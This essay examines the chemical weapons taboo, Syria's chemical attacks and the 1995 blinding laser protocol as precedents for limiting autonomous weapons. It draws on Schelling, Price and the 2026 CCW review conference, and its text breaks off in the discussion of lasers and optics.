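# The chemical weapons taboo and the blinding laser ban as precedents for limits on autonomous weapons

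## Weapon thresholds and the dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether international law should limit such weapons, but have not agreed on a binding rule. People who want one often point to two earlier limits: the rejection of poison gas, which is more than a century old, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before any army had fielded them in numbers. States have therefore agreed at least twice not to use a whole kind of weapon, but it is less clear whether they could do so again for autonomous weapons. That depends on how closely these weapons resemble gas and blinding lasers in the respects that made the earlier limits possible.

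### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how such a weapon works. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things like heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not choose the particular target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

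A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot, who may be on another continent, watches a video feed and decides on each strike. AI that only recommends targets is also excluded, since an officer still has to order the attack. An officer who approves such recommendations in a few seconds may exercise very little judgment, which is a serious but separate worry. The ability to steer itself, or to lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not bring a weapon within the definition either. A group of government experts agreed on a similar distinction in September 2026. Their description excludes any case in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing, according to a summary in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

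The definition does not require AI. A landmine crudely meets it, as do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons in service today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. Armed drones that find and strike targets by themselves are newer. Activists say that forces have used them in a few conflicts but have not rolled them out widely, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

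A total ban on autonomous weapons would come too late, and would also require navies to give up missile defences that few people object to. Any realistic limit has to allow some autonomous weapons and not others, and where it draws that line matters a good deal.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked how enemies who cannot negotiate during a war still keep to some limits. One of his examples was the absence of gas from the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Each side has to guess which restraint the other will recognise and return. Schelling listed several rules the belligerents could have followed: gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been sensible, but none stands out from the rest. Two enemies guessing separately would both think of "no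 gas", but they would probably choose different rules from among the others, and a failed first attempt could spoil the chance of any limit at all.

A limit of this sort, defined by kind rather than amount, is a threshold, and it is also easier to keep once it exists. If two armies agreed to fire no more than ten tonnes of gas a month, neither could measure the other's use well enough to know whether it had fired eleven, and an army that had fired eleven could argue that twelve was hardly worse. If they agreed to use no gas at all, the first gas shell would clearly be a breach. Schelling's other example was nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945, although the smallest overlap in power with the largest conventional bombs.

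His argument is about how easily people recognise a limit and does not depend on the weapon being especially cruel. It also does not explain why gas came to count as a separate kind of weapon.

### Three rules from the law of war

Lawyers come at the same problem from existing law, and three of its rules recur in every debate about new weapons.

The rule against unnecessary suffering forbids weapons that injure combatants more than the military purpose requires. States applied it in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed certain exploding bullets. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, so one that explodes inside his body worsens the wound with no added military benefit.

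Distinction requires attackers to aim at combatants and military objects and never at civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops and is a lawful target while they are aboard. An autonomous weapon activated during that time, with the bus as its target profile, could strike after the troops had left and the bus was carrying only civilians again.

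The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "principles of humanity" and "public conscience" where no specific rule applies. If an army invented a weapon that no treaty mentions, such as one that injured people with sound, its lawyers could not argue that the lack of a specific ban left the army free to do as it liked. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause could outlaw a weapon by itself.

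Of the three rules, the ICRC's legal case relies mainly on distinction. A bullet makes the same wound whether or not a person decided to fire it, so the rule against unnecessary suffering gives opponents of autonomous weapons little support.

### How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", which are roughly the first two rules above. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text sets out the general procedures, while separate protocols, five so far, contain the rules on particular weapons. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 members, while the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 as of May 2026, 日本時事新聞 reports.

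Members decide by consensus, which in practice means that one objection blocks a proposal, even if 127 states support it. This veto shapes drafts long before anybody uses it, since negotiators keep trimming a text until the least willing state can accept it. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol, but by long practice members adopt the protocol itself by consensus.

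The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that 163 states voted for it and nine, including China, abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution passed but is not binding. In the CCW, an objection from Russia or the United States alone can stop a decision.

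### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC proposes prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to write these rules into a new CCW protocol.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon whose machine learning keeps changing its behaviour after activation. A commander who cannot tell what such a weapon will strike cannot check in advance that its strikes will be lawful.

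The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's draft treaty language would prohibit systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or with a target profile that otherwise represents persons. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The ban is meant to address the fact that a person's legal status can change in a second. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection immediately, and a sensor that matches human shapes may well miss the change. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which that risk would not be significant. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get such weapons once armies had them.

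The ICRC wants limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the remaining autonomous weapons operate, and it wants human supervisors to be able to switch them off. It would confine these weapons to places without civilians and to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would rule out a bus as a target.

Schelling's argument favors a ban on machines that attack people by themselves over a ban on unpredictable weapons. The first is a limit of kind, close in form to "no gas", while the second is a limit of degree, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and two honest engineers could disagree about how much is too much. Even the vaguer rule has been hard to agree on. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC noted before the November conference that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the experts' final text.

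### The Review Conference of November 2026

That text took three years to produce. In 2023 CCW members told the expert group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any formal document, from a treaty to a code of conduct. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and measures against biased data and operators' tendency to trust the machine too much. They also state that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. They do not include a specific new prohibition of the kind the ICRC had asked for.

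The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with these elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

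The supporters disagreed about how quickly to move. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year and thought the remaining disagreements should be worked out during the negotiation. A slower timetable, with a draft due in 2028, had broader backing.

The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that states could start applying such a document without waiting for ratification and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The table follows the comparison in 日本時事新聞.

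| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of members | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of members | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, legal nature left open | Report to the 2028 meeting of members | 10 a year |

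Russia also holds that existing law is enough, and it seems to have objected to negotiations of any kind. The most detailed account of its conduct is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which names Russia as an objector. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors, so his account calls for some caution. The official final document confirms that members failed to adopt even an agenda, but it does not name the states that objected.

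By his account, a clear majority supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028 at the start of the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday, the word "protocol" was replaced in stages by "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the screen in the closed meeting showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed.

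In the text they then adopted, states told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle what kind. The experts are to examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. In 2028 they will report to the members and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

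The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. The mandate is some progress, since the experts must now write a document, whereas before they only collected parts for one. But the experts must adopt their report by consensus, and the members must then accept it by consensus, so Russia and the United States could still take back in 2028 anything they have conceded.

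Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and that all states with advanced technology needed to take part. The argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not limit their weapons. This is a real drawback, but the CCW, which includes all three, has not so far produced a binding limit on autonomous weapons either.

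## Chemical weapons: how the taboo formed and what Syria did to it

Schelling's argument does not explain why gas stood apart from other weapons. Artillery shells and flamethrowers also kill horribly, and no treaty bans either outright. The political scientist Richard Price asked in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) how gas, of all the new weapons of the modern era, came to carry a moral stigma, and he answered at greater length in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He uses "taboo" to mean a prohibition so strong that using the weapon marks the user as illegitimate, whatever the weapon's military value.

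Price's method, genealogy, comes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. It traces how people built a moral category through events that could have gone otherwise, without assuming that the reason people give for a rule today is the reason it began. Price therefore examined who condemned gas, when and for what purpose, rather than assuming that states banned it because it is exceptionally cruel, as most people would now say. He found that the rule owed a good deal to accident, and that powerful states used it to rank weaker ones, which pushed back.

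Price does not think that gas is necessarily a worse way to die. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, he said that the First World War novels he read singled out the tank as the new horror. An old disgust at poison probably helped the taboo form, since the Hague peace conferences prohibited poison in war almost without discussion. But the delegates dealt with gas shells separately, in a group working on limits to explosives, so they had not simply treated gas as a kind of poison.

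### The Hague declaration and its failure

At the first of these conferences, in 1899, states agreed not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Mattox (2020) points out in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that the agreement applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and lapsed as soon as a state that had not joined entered the war.

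No army had gas shells, and Price calls the declaration "almost a throwaway", because the delegates thought they were giving up nothing. Gas was condemned before it was used, whereas new weapons usually provoke an outcry after their first use, as the crossbow and the submarine did. The United States refused to sign. Its delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, saw no logic in worrying about choking men with gas while navies were free to drown hundreds by torpedoing a ship. A member of the American commission noticed "a certain disposition" at the conference to "attach odium" to this position.

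The declaration was therefore a preemptive ban, agreed before the weapon was in use, and it failed in the first great war after its adoption. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany argued that it had kept to the declaration, which mentioned only projectiles. Mattox calls this hair-splitting, although Germany's reading fits the wording. Sir Charles Ferguson, a British general, called gas "a cowardly form of warfare" and concluded that Britain had to use it too.

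Some limits lasted a little longer. The French at first forbade shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, but they allowed phosgene in February 1916, when Verdun seemed in danger, and fired prussic acid on the Somme that July. According to Mattox, gas had caused roughly 1.29 million casualties by the end of the war, and about 93 per cent of them survived. Defenders of gas used the survival rate to argue that it was the most humane weapon of the war.

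Price argues that the declaration had some value, although it would be reasonable to conclude otherwise. He argues this partly because the armies did not turn gas on civilians, and partly because the declaration had already marked gas as a separate and suspect kind of weapon. He also argues that we should judge whether a norm has survived a breach by how the violator justifies the breach and how others respond.

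### How propaganda helped to produce the Geneva Protocol

After the war, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service made gas sound formidable to win support for chemical preparations. In March 1921, *The New York Times* drew on the Service's reports for a headline about a new poison, "3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch". Such claims also frightened people into wanting a ban. The United States pushed for one at conferences in Washington in 1921–22 and Geneva in 1925, although American officials recognised that they would be giving up a material advantage.

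The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but let states make and store it. Many states joined with the reservation that it would not bind them against an enemy that broke it, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. In 1926, when the protocol was before the US Senate, members of the Chemical Warfare Service began to say that gas was not so terrible. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's fear on hysteria and propaganda. The Senate did not approve the protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

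This episode is perhaps the best evidence for Price's method. People who wanted more gas helped bring about a treaty against it by exaggerating its power, an outcome nobody would have predicted from the weapon's cruelty alone.

### "Civilised" states and everybody else

For decades, the rule protected some people much better than others. In 1919 Winston Churchill wrote that he was "strongly in favor of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he had mainly non-lethal gases in mind. In 1935 and 1936, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, although both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, condemned the attacks in a passionate speech, but Italy won the war and kept Ethiopia.

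The US military said it had nothing to learn from the use of gas against an unprepared enemy in a colonial war. Governments also ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. But when rumours of gas use came from the Spanish Civil War in 1936, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences.

Price explains the difference by the idea of "civilised" conduct. Industrial states had come to see not using gas as part of how they treated one another, and they looked down on others by the same standard. This double standard also limited the damage that Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia did to the taboo, because European governments regarded a colonial war as a separate matter and did not conclude that gas was now acceptable in Europe.

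### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Most governments expected chemical weapons to be used in the next European war. Both sides stockpiled them, but neither used them on the battlefields of Europe. The German state did, however, murder prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps. There are three main alternatives to Price's account of why neither side used chemical weapons in battle, and each has some merit.

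One explanation for why armies held back from using gas is that it was a poor weapon. Mattox lists its drawbacks for a modern army: the wind can turn, masks and suits protect the enemy, and gas is dangerous to store and move. This fits the great powers' loss of interest after 1945 better than their conduct during the Second World War. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops on D-Day, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have cost the Americans their foothold. Armies also usually abandon useless weapons without condemning them as immoral.

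Deterrence is a more serious rival explanation, since each side could answer gas with gas and bombers could reach cities full of civilians. But Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities, and the United States still did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into Pacific islands. It held back even late in the war, after Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died and racist propaganda had made using it more acceptable to the public. Price and Nina Tannenwald add in "Norms and Deterrence" (1996) that fear of retaliation did not save cities from ordinary bombing. If that fear prevented gas attacks but not attacks with high explosives, something must already have set gas apart.

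Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that military organisations prepare for the kind of war their own culture values. The German army, for instance, planned for fast movement, and contaminated ground slows an advance. Soldiers with this outlook neglected gas, were badly prepared for it and had little wish to start using it. Legro does not entirely dismiss the legal ban. Price cites evidence that the ban was one reason both Britain and Germany gave chemical preparations low priority. Roosevelt's hostility to gas had a similar effect on American budgets, and each side came to suspect that the other was better equipped.

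These explanations overlap too much for anyone to say which of them kept gas off the battlefield. Most plausibly, the taboo worked indirectly by leaving armies less ready for chemical warfare, which made the threat of retaliation more frightening. The historian Ulf Schmidt, quoted in E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, argues that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to large-scale chemical attacks.

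Whatever its causes, people later cited the restraint as an argument against chemical weapons. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, a speaker remarked that even Hitler had not used them, though nobody present knew why.

### The "poor man's bomb" and the 1993 Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. Other governments did little. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged the use of gas but said that Iran had started it, so Price slightly overstated the case when he said in his BackStory interview that Iraq refused to admit what it had done. Still, Iraq did not argue, as Germany once had, that gas was a humane weapon.

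A US senator said in 1984 that some people called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb" because they were cheap, easy to make and almost as frightening as nuclear arms. The label greatly exaggerated what gas can do. It also allowed nuclear powers to treat chemical weapons in poorer countries as a special danger while keeping their own bombs.

At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while other states kept nuclear ones. In Price's terms this was resistance to domination, but it did little to make gas respectable. The dispute was about who had to disarm, and nobody at the conference publicly defended gas as a decent way to fight.

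The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans all its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. They must also declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects member states.

Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating drinking water but becomes a chemical weapon when dropped on a town in a cylinder. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. These distinctions complicate the ban on gas in borderline cases, and Syria exploited that.

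### The attacks in Syria

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed hundreds of people, and Price gives a figure of 1,400. UN inspectors reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, according to UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013), but they had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Human Rights Watch had traced the rockets' paths to a base of the Republican Guard, an elite Syrian force, and that Western diplomats agreed. Russia questioned some of the findings.

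President Obama had threatened consequences if Syria used chemical weapons. He prepared air strikes but then accepted a deal with Russia that required Syria to join the Convention and give up its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships had carried out of the country by June 2014. Inspectors soon began to doubt that the declaration was complete.

The attacks continued, often with chlorine, which the deal could not remove because it has many ordinary uses. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW that could name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for using mustard gas. It also found the government responsible for the sarin attack that killed at least 87 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Syria rejected the finding as the work of the United States and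 other Western governments (Syrian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017). Russia had vetoed an extension of the investigation two days before its report reached the Council (Arms Control Association, *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*).

In June 2018 OPCW members bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. They could do this because, unlike CCW members, they do not need consensus. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, but it cannot convict anyone or formally declare a state in breach.

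The OPCW's report on Douma (2023), published almost five years after the attack, shows how its investigators work. Syria never let them visit the site. They examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and modelled how the gas had spread and how the cylinders had fallen. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings, and that one of them killed 43 people whom the team could name. They also tested the claim that the scene was staged and found no concrete evidence for it.

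| Attack | Agent | Known harm | Who blamed Syrian government forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Sarin | Hundreds killed | Human Rights Watch and Western governments |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 named people injured | OPCW team, 2026 |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin | At least 87 killed | UN–OPCW joint investigation, 2017 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 named people killed | OPCW team, 2023 |

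The table lists only some of the best-documented cases. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted at least 336 chemical attacks. They attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government and found that most came after Ghouta.

### What it cost the Syrian government

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. After the attack on Douma, it bombed chemical weapons sites together with Britain and France. These strikes were brief and did not change the course of the war. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the gas attack, so the government achieved its aim there.

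The diplomatic penalty came later. In April 2020, the OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The sarin implied that Syria had not declared everything. OPCW members gave the government 90 days to account for what it still had, but it did not. In April 2021 they suspended its rights to vote, sit on the executive council and hold office, the first time they had punished a member in this way. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal.

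Much more came out after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities gave investigators full access for the first time, and in January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published the findings on Kafr Zeita. That May, it announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Newsday (2026) reports that Assad's government had declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

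Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, before meeting all the original conditions. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) notes that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open in late June. It adds that the decision does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who ordered the attacks.

### Whether the breaches weakened the taboo

In October 2013, two months after Ghouta, Price argued in a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas. The public outcry was far louder than it had been over Iraq, and Syria had just joined the Convention. He saw no "stampede" of other governments wanting to follow Syria's example.

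Price was also answering writers such as John Mueller and Charli Carpenter, who wondered why 1,400 deaths from gas mattered more than 100,000 from other weapons. He replied that no country had been considering intervention before the gas attacks, so the attention to gas had not displaced some better effort to protect civilians. Carpenter still worried that this attention might make other atrocities seem more permissible, though she agreed that this was an empirical question.

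The E-International Relations article questions whether Syria shows that the norm has grown stronger at all. The threatened strikes after Ghouta never came, prosecutions seemed unlikely, and continued attacks showed that gas was still useful for terror and control. The article sees a greater danger in chemicals that governments do not call chemical weapons. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with an incapacitating gas that killed at least 125 hostages. If police forces get used to such agents, armies may find them easier to accept. People who never question the taboo could also be out of practice at explaining why it should cover a new case.

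Price's claim looks weaker now than it did in 2013. He was right that few governments would rush to copy Syria, but Syria itself joined the Convention, hid part of its arsenal and kept using chemical weapons for years. Russia and Sudan have since been accused of using them too, and both deny it. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces in Ukraine had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had used tear gas as a method of warfare. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies called the practice widespread. OPCW laboratories found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, though the experts who collected the evidence had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2025 the United States also accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons the previous year and imposed sanctions, but gave few details.

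Denials like these are some evidence that the taboo is alive, since a government that expected no penalty would have less reason to lie, but they are also easy to make. Punishment is better evidence, but only if it hurts the violator more than the attack helps, and for Assad it apparently did not. The choice of chemicals is also mixed evidence. Chlorine and tear gas are less deadly than sarin and easier to explain away, which suggests that governments still see a line and would rather not be caught far beyond it. But if they can use the milder agents repeatedly and withstand the penalties, the line will move. A government openly defending gas as a legitimate weapon, as Germany did in the First World War, would be a worse sign than another attack that the attacker denies.

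## Blinding lasers: a ban agreed before the weapon was fielded

Campaigners against gas in the 1920s could point to more than a million casualties. Those who wanted to ban blinding lasers had hardly any to cite, so they invoked the victims of gas. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. On 13 October 1995, CCW members adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

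Louise Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) is the most detailed account of how the ban was agreed. She was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and attended the negotiations. She supported the ban but is open about the weak points in its text.

### How close the weapons were

A laser can blind because the front of the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating it about 100,000 times. The burn takes a fraction of a second, and no treatment reverses it. Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and later to guide bombs. Many of these devices could also damage eyes, but hardly anyone wanted to ban them because they made other weapons more accurate.

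By the 1990s, some companies were making lasers to attack sensors and eyes directly. In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco showed a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. One of the main uses listed in its sales leaflet was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Norinco claimed the device could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

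The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was small enough to mount on an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, but it could burn a retina at 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). On 31 August 1995, the army ordered 50 of them, along with 25 low-power versions for training, and planned to buy about 2,500 in all. A caption in Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995) gives a smaller first order of 20. By some estimates, the United States had already spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It had sent two prototypes, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops never used them.

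### "Better blind than dead"

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first two dealt mainly with the technology and its effects on the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. The fourth brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but most participants favoured a new CCW protocol.

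The US Army's chief lawyer had set out the case for blinding lasers in an opinion that the ICRC reprints as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). He argued that a laser injury is "more humane" than those from shells, mines and bullets, which also blind people and often kill them. He added that the law does not require wounds to heal when the war ends. He also found the proposed ban odd because it would allow a laser measuring the distance to a tank to blind a soldier riding on it, but would make it illegal to aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

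Opponents of blinding lasers answered the argument "better blind than dead" by pointing out that most soldiers hit by conventional weapons survive. Peters (1996) notes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Human Rights Watch, which Ann Peters represented at the conference, added that armies would use lasers together with guns. A newly blinded soldier cannot take cover, and an attacker who cannot tell from a distance whether the laser has worked will probably shoot as well. This seems a good answer to the claim that lasers would save lives, but it does not settle whether they were already illegal.

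The ICRC said in 1995 that blinding lasers were unlawful because blinding causes unnecessary suffering. Burrus Carnahan, a retired air force lawyer who had helped clear the 1988 opinion, disagreed in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (1996). He pointed out that the rule weighs suffering against military advantage, so a weapon that causes terrible wounds can still be lawful. But by that test, the legality of blinding lasers depended on how useful they were, and the Pentagon was about to conclude that they were not very useful.

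### How the Pentagon changed its mind

France had asked for a review of the CCW mainly because of landmines, and lasers got onto the agenda only because Sweden kept pushing to include them. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the CCW's consensus rule, its opposition could have been enough to stop the protocol.

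Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums urged the administration to reconsider. President Clinton answered in February that talks on lasers would divert attention from landmines. Peters found this unconvincing because the three men were leading supporters of a landmine ban. In May, a report by Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser programmes, many of them unknown to the public. Norinco's sales leaflet also helped the case for a ban, because governments that had thought the weapon was far off could now see one for sale.

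On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to William Perry, the defence secretary. After a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, Perry announced on 1 September that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and support negotiations. The army had ordered the LCMS the day before, and the conference in Vienna was just over three weeks away. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable, "whether legal or not", and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

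### The four articles

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four short articles. Its negotiators began with a broader draft that would have prohibited using laser beams to blind people "as a method of warfare".

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. These words came from Perry's statement, and delegates read them differently. The Americans thought the words covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a second function, and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text, so the ban covers weapons even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions".

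Article 1 protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted this limit so that it could keep lasers that attack optical systems. The article also forbids members to transfer the banned weapons to any state or non-state entity. Austria had argued that a member could otherwise supply them to a country outside the treaty, which might well use them.

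Article 2 was the hardest article to agree on. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers using rangefinders would blind people by accident and then face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. Germany proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who did so on his own initiative. A few delegations settled the wording in private on the evening of 3 October. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanent blindness, including training their forces.

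Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, such as the injury to the soldier riding on the tank. In the same private talks, delegates extended the exemption to lasers "used against optical equipment".

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to less than 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person at that limit sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, told delegates that the scale suited cataracts, which blur vision, better than lasers, which destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, so the article contains both a description and a figure. Because the test uses both eyes together, a soldier who lost the sight in one eye to a laser but could still see well with the other would apparently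 not count as blind.

### A laser aimed at binoculars

If a soldier watches the battlefield on a screen connected to a camera, an enemy laser can overload the camera's sensor without reaching the soldier's eyes. If the laser blinds somebody else who happens to be in its path, Article 3 clearly applies.

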